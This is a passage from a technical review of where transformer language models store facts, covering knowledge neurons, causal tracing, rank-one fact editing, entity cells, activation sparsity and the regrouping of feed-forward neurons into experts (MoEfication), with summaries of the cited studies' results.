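The second way needs no feed-forward layer. The matrices that produce the output of the attention heads map each subject and each relation to the sum of all its answers. "France" contributes Paris and the French president, "capital" contributes Paris, Rome and every other capital, and Paris scores highest because it is the only answer in both sums. The number of *attention* weights then has to grow with the number of facts.

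The proofs assume random, fixed token vectors and a separate set of answers for each relation, and they show only that suitable weights exist. To test what training achieves, Nichani and colleagues trained models of many shapes and searched for the largest set of facts that each could learn with at least 99% accuracy. The size of this set grew in proportion to the total parameter count. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, models could make up for a smaller feed-forward layer with more attention weights, and the reverse, as long as attention had enough capacity to find the relevant tokens. This is fairly strong evidence that both attention and feed-forward weights can hold facts, at least in a one-layer model. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models store facts this way, and in which layers.

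### Layers built to hold facts

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) report in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* that the guarantee of Nichani and colleagues falls short of the theoretical optimum by a factor on the order of (log F)¹¹ for F facts. With natural logarithms, that factor is about 40 billion for 10,000 facts, so the theorem describes a growth rate but does not indicate how large a real layer needs to be.

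Dugan and colleagues built a layer that, in their experiments, needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction. A small network maps each key to a compressed code, and a matrix then expands the code into a vector that scores highest for the right answer. They also found that the layers that stored the most facts were harder for the rest of a transformer to use.

Garcia and colleagues explain why with a quantity they call the margin, the lead of the right answer's score over that of a wrong one. A layer stores a fact as soon as the margin is above zero, but attention delivers only a noisy copy of the key, and a slim lead doesn't survive the noise. Their own layer is gated, with two random input vectors gᵢ and uᵢ for each neuron and the activation

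aᵢ(x) = (x·gᵢ)(x·uᵢ)

Each neuron's value is the sum of all the stored answers, weighted by the neuron's activation on their keys. Together the neurons approximate the squared match (k·x)², and the number of parameters needed to store F facts grows as F log F. This is the slowest growth possible for a memory with a fixed number of bits per parameter, because identifying one of F answers takes log₂ F bits for each fact. The paper argues that designs that place facts in individual neurons cannot match this rate.

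The best version of the constructed layer still needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent on the same facts. Training evidently finds a more compact solution than current theory can describe, so we cannot assume that trained layers have the same structure as constructed ones.

They also trained a one-layer transformer on facts about books and authors, with a frozen fact-storing layer inside it, then replaced that layer with one in which 10% of the facts were different. The model gave the new answers and kept the unchanged ones almost perfectly, and perplexity on other text rose by only 2%. The layer as a whole was a module, though largely because the team had trained the rest of the model around it. The swap gives no evidence of separate parts inside the layer.

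### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) also measured capacity, in *Physics of Language Models*, by training GPT-2-style models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, universities, employers and other attributes. Because the data are random, the number of bits in them is known, and a model's prediction error on names and attributes shows how many of those bits it has learned. Each person's attributes contain 47.6 bits and the name adds about 7, so a million people come to roughly 55 million bits.

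Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth or width, so a model would need around 30 million parameters to store the facts about the million people. With 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used strings of random tokens instead and counted everything the model retained about them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels.

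| Source | Training data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 16-bit weights | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 32-bit weights | 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |

The constant clearly depends on the data, the training and what one counts. The proportionality to parameter count is the sturdier finding.

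Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models without any feed-forward layers, and with 1,000 exposures to each fact these still stored about 2 bits per parameter. The smaller models held less in total, but an attention weight stored about as much as a feed-forward weight. With 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers lowered the ratio by a factor of more than 1.5, so these layers seem to help a model learn facts it sees less often. This agrees with the two solutions of Nichani and colleagues. Neither result shows where an ordinary model, which has both kinds of layer, stores its facts.

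### Shared weights and separate modules

A layer can thus be an excellent memory without having any modules. The measured capacities also make the extreme alternative, one neuron per fact, implausible for a model that is close to full. In a model with d = 768, an ungated neuron has 1,536 weights. At 2 bits per weight, it would have to store about 3,000 bits, enough for all the attributes of about 60 people in the biographies.

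Larger modules are different because capacity grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Ten groups of neurons could each hold a tenth of the facts with little overhead, provided that something keeps the other nine groups inactive. Mixtures of experts come close to this arrangement. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than dense models with the same total number of parameters, although they used 8.8% of those parameters for any one input. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested a large set of published models on 1,400 factual questions. Among the mixtures of experts, total parameter count accounted for 67% of the variation in scores, and the number of parameters active on each input accounted for 41%. Experts that are inactive on most questions apparently still hold knowledge used to answer others.

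So in theory, a dense layer can have coarse modules or lack them, with nearly the same number of weights either way. Whether it develops them depends on training and can't be inferred from capacity figures.

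## Where facts are stored, and whether editing shows it

To find out where a trained model keeps a particular fact, researchers change the model's activations or weights and see what happens to its answer. Take the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, and some neuron or layer in the model. One could claim three different things about them:

- Influence: changing the activations there makes "Dublin" more or less likely.
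- Editability: changing the weights there can make the model name another city, such as Cork, as Ireland's capital.
- Exclusive storage: the weights there hold the link between Ireland and Dublin, and no other weights do.

Even if silencing or editing a layer changes a model's answer, the fact may not be stored only in that layer. For example, an early layer might turn "Ireland" into "Dublin", while a later layer only strengthens whichever answer is already leading. Silencing the later layer would make "Dublin" less likely. An engineer could also edit the later layer to add "Cork" whenever the residual stream contains "Ireland", even though the layer held nothing about Ireland before the edit. A fact would have its own module only if it were stored almost entirely in one set of neurons and those neurons did little else.

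### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. Their version has 12 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each. Given the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored neurons with integrated gradients, a method that adds up a neuron's effect on the output as its activation rises from zero to its normal level:

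score = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, P(z) is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron has activation z, and P′ is the slope of P. Because the formula varies only one neuron's activation, the result equals P(a) − P(0). If the probability of "Dublin" is 60% normally and 52% when the neuron is set to zero, the score is 0.08.

Some high-scoring neurons may respond to the prompt's grammar or wording rather than to the fact. To filter these out, the team wrote each fact in about nine different ways and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of the paraphrases. They adjusted the cut-off for each relation until facts had between two and five neurons on average. The reported average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore results from how they set the cut-off and doesn't measure how many neurons a fact needs.

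For Ireland and Dublin, two neurons remained, in layers 9 and 10. The team then collected web sentences that mention both places and masked the word "Dublin". The two neurons had high activations on sentences that call Dublin the capital of Ireland and low activations on sentences that only recommend a visit. This suggests that they respond to the relation, not just to the two names appearing together. However, the comparison did not include sentences about other capitals, so the neurons might respond to any mention of a capital city. Consistent with this, two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

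Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the team instead chose neurons for their high activation, the changes were −1.5% and −1.3%. The suppression result is partly circular, because the team had already used the score to select neurons whose silencing lowers the probability. Doubling is a more independent test. The 29% fall is relative, so the probability of "Dublin" would drop from 60% to about 43%, and the model might well still give the right answer.

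Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the knowledge neurons' values and added eight times the new answer's vector. The model then ranked the new answer first for 34.4% of facts, compared with none when they edited random neurons. In another test, they deleted the values of the 20 neurons that occurred most often among facts about places of birth. Perplexity rose by 107% on that relation and by 1% on other relations. The harm was selective, but it affected a whole relation rather than a single fact. The team tried only four relations and reported no random-neuron comparison for this test.

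### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a different method on models that read from left to right. Causal tracing compares three runs of the model. Applied to Ireland, it works like this:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The capital of Ireland is", and the researcher records all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the token vectors of "Ireland", so the model will probably give a wrong answer.
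3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts one vector from the clean run back in its place.

If the probability of "Dublin" is 1% in the corrupted run and 41% in the restored run, the vector has an indirect effect of 40 percentage points.

The team traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

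In a further experiment, the team restored the clean state in one layer while freezing that token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers mostly kept it. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. This suggests that the middle feed-forward layers are essential for processing the subject.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers write properties of the subject into the residual stream, and that attention later carries them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store a given fact equally well, so even their account does not tie a fact to one particular layer.

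### The rank-one edit

If a middle layer stores facts, changing its weights should change a fact. Meng and colleagues treated the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as a linear associative memory, like the one in the previous section, and inserted a new pair with the formula

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

- W is the layer's second matrix, with one neuron's value vector in each column, and Ŵ is the edited matrix.
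- k lists the activations of all the layer's neurons at the last token of "Ireland", averaged over 50 random pieces of preceding text. It is the key of the stored pair, not the key of a neuron.
- v is the output that the layer should now produce for k. A numerical search finds a v that makes the model answer "Cork" while changing its continuations of "Ireland is a" as little as possible.
- C records how strongly the layer's activations occur together in a sample of Wikipedia text.
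- Λ is the difference between the wanted and the current output, scaled so that the edit has exactly the right size.

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the layer now produces the wanted output. For any other list of activations q, the output shifts by Λ(kᵀC⁻¹q), which the matrix C keeps small for typical text.

In the toy layer from the first section, the input (2, −1) produces activations of 2, 0, 0 and 1, and an output of (1, 4). Suppose the output should be (3, 4), and let C be the identity matrix. The edit then changes the value of neuron 1 from (1, 1) to (1.8, 1) and that of neuron 4 from (−1, 2) to (−0.6, 2). The input (2, 1) also activates neuron 1, so the edit changes the output for that input from (2, 5) to (3.6, 5).

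The edit is therefore spread over all the neurons that respond to the subject. It tests whether a layer can hold a new fact, but not whether individual neurons have separate functions.

The team tested the method on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements such as a wrong profession for Pierre Curie. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL.

| Edit | Prefers new answer | Also in paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
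|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Rank-one edit | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The rank-one edit generalised to new wordings of the edited fact and did little harm to the model's recall of facts about similar subjects. The knowledge-neuron edit barely improved on the unedited GPT-2, but Dai and colleagues had developed it for BERT.

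The team also repeated the edit at different layers and tokens. It generalised best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to the layers identified by causal tracing. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

### Editing away from the traced layer

Tracing and editing results matched when averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the match also holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing places the Ireland fact in layer 17, then editing layer 17 should work better for that fact than for one that tracing places elsewhere.

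They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different depths by restoring five adjacent layers at a time. They then applied the rank-one edit at each of nine layers separately and measured how far it raised the probability of the false answer towards 100%.

The tracing effect barely predicted edit success. Its correlation with success was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

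The edit scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, which is the same input that tracing uses.

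These results show that being able to edit a fact at a layer does not mean the fact is stored there. An edit at layer 6 can override a fact that tracing places in layers 16 to 20. The conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable would explain part of this, but edits also succeeded at layers 1 and 25. Hase and colleagues still defend tracing as a guide to where a model's activations carry information about a fact, which they consider a different question from where best to intervene.

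*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a reason why an edit can work even in a layer that doesn't store the fact. It shows that a rank-one edit is roughly equivalent to changing a layer's activations along a single direction. A direction that can change the model's answer probably exists in any feed-forward layer between two components that exchange the relevant information, whether or not the layer recalls the fact. In experiments on factual recall, changing activations along such a direction strongly promoted a false answer, but replacing the layer's whole activation vector did not.

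In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted methods for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at a given location. They found that the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model, and concluded that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the targeted behaviour. A more informative experiment would search equally hard for an edit at the chosen location and at others, then compare the results.

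### Facts or patterns of words

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, asked whether the method of Dai and colleagues finds anything specific to facts. They applied it in BERT to the grammatical agreement between words such as "this" or "these" and the noun that follows.

The method worked just as well for grammar as for facts. It identified one neuron in layer 10 for 93% of the pairs of "this" and a noun, and for 75% of the pairs with "that". It identified another, in layer 9, for all the pairs with "these" or "those". Neither neuron was identified for pairs of the opposite grammatical number. Silencing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". Grammar neurons and fact neurons were in the same upper layers, and the measures of how sharply they were localised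 fell in the same range.

The plural neuron is a good example of functional specialisation, but Niu and colleagues doubt that it stores a grammatical rule. Silencing it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often precedes plural nouns but can precede singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together. Editing the number neurons also reversed at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. An earlier evaluation they cite found that knowledge-neuron edits to facts succeeded in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. It is therefore well established that these neurons influence the model's output, but the rest of the model mostly determines it.

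Niu and colleagues then tested whether rank-one edits carried over to reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The edits themselves succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases across the team's datasets, but the scores for reversed statements and synonyms were much lower.

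Meng and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that edits work in only one direction, so changing a statement and its reverse takes two edits. This defends the claim that a layer can hold an association, but only by weakening the meaning of "fact", because the layer would hold one link from "Canada" to "Ottawa" and a separate link back. Niu and colleagues prefer to call such links "token expression patterns". Their results are stronger evidence against calling the links "knowledge" than against localisation, since a pattern of words can also have a definite location.

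They also found that the division of labour in causal tracing, with feed-forward layers at the subject and attention at the end, was not visible for grammar or for many individual facts.

### The last layer of GPT-2 Small

Most of the knowledge neurons in BERT are in its top layers. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) examined the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and concluded that its supposed knowledge neurons store no facts.

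Balogh first identified 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons as routing neurons. They reflect how predictable the next word is, and promote common words or suppress wrong candidates, but don't supply facts. He then scored neurons with integrated gradients on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt were routing neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Balogh reports this as a 36.5-fold enrichment, but his figures give about 41. Eight routing neurons scored highly on at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the prompts concerned unrelated facts.

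Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 points across 20 prompts, with increases for 17 of them. Balogh argues that attention brings the fact into the residual stream and the feed-forward layer only amplifies or suppresses it. In another test, he added up the contributions of the remaining roughly 3,000 neurons on 160 prompts. The correct word ranked in the top ten for 18 of these prompts, but for none of the 15 about capital cities.

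The same neurons appear repeatedly, which is good evidence that they are not specific to particular facts. The rise in probability is harder to interpret, because in the method of Dai and colleagues a high score means that silencing the neuron lowers the probability of the correct answer. Either Balogh ranked neurons by the size of their effect regardless of its direction, or the neurons behave differently when silenced together, and he does not say which.

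The study also covers only one layer of one small model. Balogh leaves open whether his conclusion applies to BERT, and there is some reason to doubt that it does, because facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons in BERT. He suggests that rank-one edits change routing rather than stored facts. But Meng and colleagues made their edits in the middle layers, at the subject token. On their account, the model recalls the fact before the last layer, so they too would expect that layer to retrieve little. Balogh accepts that middle layers can promote correct answers.

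### Facts in newer models

The layers that matter most for factual recall differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking early feed-forward layers damaged recall the most in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1-8B. In Llama 3.2-3B and most of Alibaba's Qwen models, blocking early attention layers did the most damage. Conclusions from GPT-2 and GPT-J may therefore not apply even to models of similar design.

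Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. For a question about Ireland's capital, they would first find a layer after which the vector at "Ireland" needs no more processing, by copying the vector from that layer into all later ones and checking whether the model still answers "Dublin". They would then pass the vector directly from one layer to a much later one, and fill the skipped layers with activations from the same question about another country, such as France. If the model still answered "Dublin", the skipped layers were unnecessary.

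In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For most facts, at least one alternative set of layers was also sufficient. This is direct evidence against exclusive storage, at least at the level of layers. Hochman and colleagues suggest that it also explains the mismatch Hase and colleagues found, because an edit works if it intervenes at a stage the computation has to pass through, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. However, their layers include both attention and feed-forward parts, and the alternative sets appeared only when they disturbed the model, which may not use them otherwise.

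Redundancy also occurs among neurons. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, in which separate subsets of neurons can each express the same fact. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) found that some facts have no fixed set of knowledge neurons. It proposes that particular neurons still express these facts, but that which neurons do so depends on how the question is phrased, and that attention helps to select them.

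The best recent evidence for localised neurons concerns people and places rather than single facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one subject across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They call these entity cells. For 99% of the 200 well-known subjects they tried in Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

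Multiplying a cell's activation by a negative number tests what the cell does. With a factor of −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 showed a similarly selective effect. Reversing the activation is a harsher intervention than ablation because it adds the opposite of the cell's normal output, so the model might still recall facts about Obama perfectly well if the cell were only silenced.

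The team also ran the reverse test, replacing the subject's name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They gave X the average vector of many subjects, then activated a single subject's cell or cells. They used 109 questions that the model could answer given the real name. A correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when the team activated another subject's cell. The 63.3% is somewhat inflated because they used only cells that had passed the first test and tuned the intervention's strength for each subject.

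The same cell usually responded to misspellings of a name, and the team found similar results for acronyms and other languages. These results are hard to explain if the cell only detects particular tokens. But an entity cell identifies a subject rather than holding one fact about it. A cell for Ireland would give the model access to the country's capital, language and currency, and other weights could still supply "Dublin". Yona and colleagues also found candidate entity cells in the early layers of six other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but they had weaker evidence that those neurons affect recall.

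## Sparse activation and the regrouping of neurons into experts

A layer passes the test of conditional use only if much of it is idle on any one input. Few groups of neurons could have been idle in the small model that Geva and colleagues annotated, but larger ReLU models activate a much smaller share of their neurons. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that 90% of inputs, each the vector at a single position, activated fewer than 5% of the neurons in a fine-tuned T5-Large. The table gives the average share of active neurons before and after fine-tuning on three tasks: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and RACE (reading comprehension).

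| T5 model | Parameters | Pre-trained | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 million | 4.18% | 5.53% | 5.59% | 4.94% |
| Base | 200 million | 2.85% | 2.24% | 3.25% | 3.08% |
| Large | 700 million | 2.17% | 2.50% | 2.44% | 1.98% |
| XLarge | 3 billion | 1.52% | 2.46% | 2.45% | 1.79% |

Before fine-tuning, each larger model is sparser than the last. After fine-tuning, the trend is weaker, and on SST-2 the Base model is slightly sparser than the next two sizes up.

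In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured how many of T5-Base's feed-forward neurons were active during training. About half were active at the start, as expected with random weights, which make about half of the match scores positive. By the end, 2.7% were active on average, and 12% in the densest layer.

Different inputs activate different neurons. Li and colleagues measured activity over 409,600 token positions and found that, in the first layer, about 93.5% of neurons were active less than 10% of the time, but 99% were active more than 1% of the time and none was permanently idle. The low average rate of activation therefore does not come from a few neurons that are always active while the rest are never used. These results do not show whether the neurons work in groups.

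### Sparsity without anything to learn

Sparse activation also emerges when a model is trained on random images or labels, so it does not by itself show that each neuron has specialised in a subject. Li and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, which has the same kind of feed-forward layer but classifies images. In one experiment they gave every image a random label, and in another they replaced the images with random pixels. In both, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. In a third experiment they combined random images with random labels and never showed the same pair twice, so there was nothing to learn. The middle layers were denser, with roughly 10% to 20% of neurons active, but this was still far below the initial 50%.

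They suspect that the cause lies in training itself, and they prove part of this for a network's last layer at the start of training. With squared error, aᵢ for the activations, vᵢ for the values and y for the target, the loss is

L = ½|Σ aᵢvᵢ − y|²

For an active neuron j, the slope of the loss is

∂L/∂aⱼ = aⱼ|vⱼ|² + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) − vⱼ·y, with the sum over all i other than j

The first term is always positive, and the last two are zero on average because the values are still random. Lowering the activation therefore reduces the error on average, whatever the target is. An untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and lowering its activation is the quickest way to reduce that noise. The proof no longer applies once the values have adapted to the targets, although the decline in T5-Base continued for some time after that.

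Sparsity is thus a precondition for modules and weak evidence of them. Training on noise would produce it too.

### Gated models have few exact zeros

Counting exact zeros would reveal little about sparsity in SwiGLU models, so Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many small activations they could set to zero with little loss of accuracy. They kept the largest activations until these made up at least a fraction p of the total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. If five neurons have activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, then p = 0.8 keeps the first two and sets the other 60% to zero. They lowered p until average accuracy over a set of benchmarks fell to 99% of its original level, and called the share of activations set to zero at that point the critical sparsity.

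| Model | Neuron activations | Gate output only | Layer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemma3-12B | 69% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 53% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 28% | 37% |

In the two middle columns, the zeros replace the activations of whole neurons or only the output of their gates. The last column is a control in which the zeros replace entries of the vector that enters the layer. This vector has passed through no activation function and has no obvious reason to be sparse, yet between 29% and 51% of its entries are dispensable. Any list of numbers with many small entries can lose them with little effect. If the numbers followed a bell curve centred on zero, removing the 35% closest to zero would reduce the total magnitude by only 10%. The dispensable share of neurons is 15 to 26 percentage points higher than the control, and that difference is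 the better measure of how sparse the neurons are.

Critical sparsity also varied considerably between tasks and was higher in the larger instruction-tuned models, reaching 84% in Gemma3-27B. The same team examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses 8 of its 128 experts per layer for each token. The neurons inside each expert were at least as sparse as those of dense models, so even a predefined expert does not work as a single unit.

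Models without SwiGLU are still very sparse. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of activations were exactly zero in Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA model with squared-ReLU feed-forward layers. In a GPT-style model with 162 million parameters and the same activation function, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training. Changing the activation function later is harder. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), switching a model with 1.5 billion parameters from Swish to ReLU during fine-tuning made 80% of activations zero, but the model stayed competitive only if its earlier training had randomly mixed the two functions. A layer's apparent sparsity therefore depends heavily on the activation function its designers choose before training.

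### Why engineers group the neurons

Knowing that most neurons will be idle saves little computation by itself, because a program has to compute the activations to identify the idle neurons, and that is much of the layer's work. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) notes that in a gated layer the final activation is known too late to skip either of the two input matrices, so it uses one of them as an early signal. According to Szatkowski and colleagues, computing all the activations takes over two-thirds of the layer's work, and computing the gate takes about one-third.

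Scattered neurons are also inefficient to compute on hardware built to multiply whole blocks of numbers. When Li and colleagues kept only the 128 largest activations in each layer of the 11-billion-parameter T5, the time to generate each token fell by only about 10%.

MoEfication addresses both problems by dividing the neurons into fixed groups and training a small router to predict which groups an input will need. It does not change the layer's weights. Zhang and colleagues proposed two ways of forming the groups.

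The first method treats each neuron's key as a point in space and clusters the points into groups of equal size. Neurons with similar keys respond to similar inputs, so they should tend to be active together.

The second way uses the activations themselves. Two neurons n and m are linked with the strength

co-activation(n, m) = Σ hₙ(x)hₘ(x), summed over the inputs x for which both are positive

where hₙ(x) is the match between x and the key of neuron n. An algorithm then divides this network of links into equal groups so that the links it cuts are as weak as possible. It merges strongly linked neurons into larger units, splits the network of units in two repeatedly, and finally swaps individual neurons between groups where this helps.

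In the toy layer from the first section, the inputs (2, −1) and (3, −1) both activate neurons 1 and 4, so the formula adds 2 × 1 and 3 × 1 to the link between them. The input (2, 1) activates neurons 1 and 2 and adds 2 × 1 to their link. The link between neurons 1 and 4 is then 5, the link between neurons 1 and 2 is 2, and all the others are zero. Dividing the layer into {1, 4} and {2, 3} cuts only the link of 2, while dividing it into {1, 2} and {3, 4} would cut the link of 5.

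Zhang and colleagues put 32 neurons in each expert, so a layer of T5-Large, with 4,096 neurons, has 128 experts. Smaller experts would make the router's job more expensive, and larger ones would contain more idle neurons. They tried several routers:

- The similarity router averages the keys in each expert and selects the experts whose average points most nearly in the same direction as the input.
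- The trained router is a network with one small hidden layer that predicts the sum of the positive activations in each expert. Training it on about 500,000 input vectors takes several minutes per layer.
- The oracle computes all the activations first and selects the experts with the largest sums. It saves no work, but shows roughly how well a perfect router could do.

With co-activation groups and trained routers, the T5 models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters. T5-XLarge kept nearly 98% of its performance on SST-2 and MNLI with 10% of its neurons, whereas T5-Small needed 30% to 40% to do the same. Across a wider set of tasks, T5-Large scored 1.5 points lower on average with 20% of its neurons, and briefly fine-tuning the value matrices reduced the drop to 0.3 points. The method also worked on BERT after its smooth activation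 function was replaced with ReLU and the model was trained for another 400 steps, but BERT needed 30% to 40% of its neurons to keep 97% of its performance.

Using a quarter of the feed-forward parameters made T5-Large about twice as fast on a CPU and 1.2 times as fast on a GPU. The paper concludes that feed-forward layers are "naturally mixtures of experts".

### What random groups achieve

That conclusion depends on how well arbitrary groups would do. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on T5-Large, selecting 20% of the neurons in each layer. For the random groups, they took the neurons in the order the model stores them, which is arbitrary. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

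| Groups | Router | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | None | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Oracle | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Random | Trained | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Random | Similarity | 90.3 | 75.9 | 56.7 |
| Clustered keys | Oracle | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Clustered keys | Trained | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Clustered keys | Similarity | 86.7 | 66.3 | 63.6 |
| Co-activation | Oracle | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
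| Co-activation | Trained | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Co-activation | Similarity | 92.2 | 81.4 | 71.0 |

With a trained router, random groups keep 98%, 94% and 92% of the original accuracy on the three tasks. Guessing would score about 50%, 33% and 25%, but random groups still keep between 89% and 95% of the accuracy above those levels. Most of the retained performance therefore does not require meaningful grouping. With an oracle, random groups come within about two points of the original on every task.

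Much of this follows from how few neurons are active. If 2.5% of the 4,096 neurons are active, and those 102 neurons are scattered at random over 128 groups, about 44% of the groups would have no active neurons. The 26 groups with the most active neurons would contain nearly 60 of the 102. They would capture an even larger share of the layer's output if the router selected groups with strong activations, as the oracle does. A layer can lose much of the remaining output without changing the model's answer to a multiple-choice question.

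The grouping still makes a difference with a trained router. Random groups lose 2.1, 5.4 and 6.3 points on the three tasks, while co-activation groups lose 0.8, 2.0 and 2.3, just over 60% less in each case.

A cruder router gives stronger evidence of structure. It represents each expert by the key of one neuron drawn at random from the group. With random groups, accuracy fell to 65.9%, 36.3% and 29.2%, not far above guessing. With co-activation groups, accuracy was 85.3%, 68.5% and 54.7%. Knowing one neuron in a co-activation group evidently helps a lot to predict what the others will do, which would not happen if neurons activated independently.

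T5's neurons do show real patterns of co-activation, but MoEfication's success in saving computation is poor evidence for them. The patterns could also have an uninteresting explanation, such as several neurons all responding to commas or being near-duplicates of one useful neuron.

### General and rare experts

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often the router selected each expert in the encoder of T5-Small, fine-tuned on SST-2. Some experts were selected for over 80% of inputs and others for under 10%. The router selected 20% of the experts each time, so even use would have put every expert at 20%. In the last encoder layer, inputs that used the same rarely selected expert resembled each other much more than they resembled the inputs of other experts. The inputs of frequently selected experts did not cluster in this way. The paper describes a mix of general experts, which are used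 for most inputs, and input-specific ones, which "may work in specific domains or tasks".

The count comes from the smallest model and a single task about film reviews, so it can hardly show specialisation by domain. It should also be repeated with random groups. Li and colleagues found a few neurons that are active about half the time, and any group that happened to contain several of them would be popular. The resemblance among a rare expert's inputs is partly built in as well, because inputs that match the same few keys must have something in common. (Whether such groups correspond to functions that people can name takes other tests, which the next section describes.)

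Permanently removing the smallest weights from T5-Large lowered accuracy on SST-2 much more than choosing experts for each input did. This supports the view that the model uses different neurons for different inputs. Removing small weights is a crude form of pruning, but the result fits the finding that nearly all neurons are active on at least some inputs.

### Fine-tuning with clustered neurons

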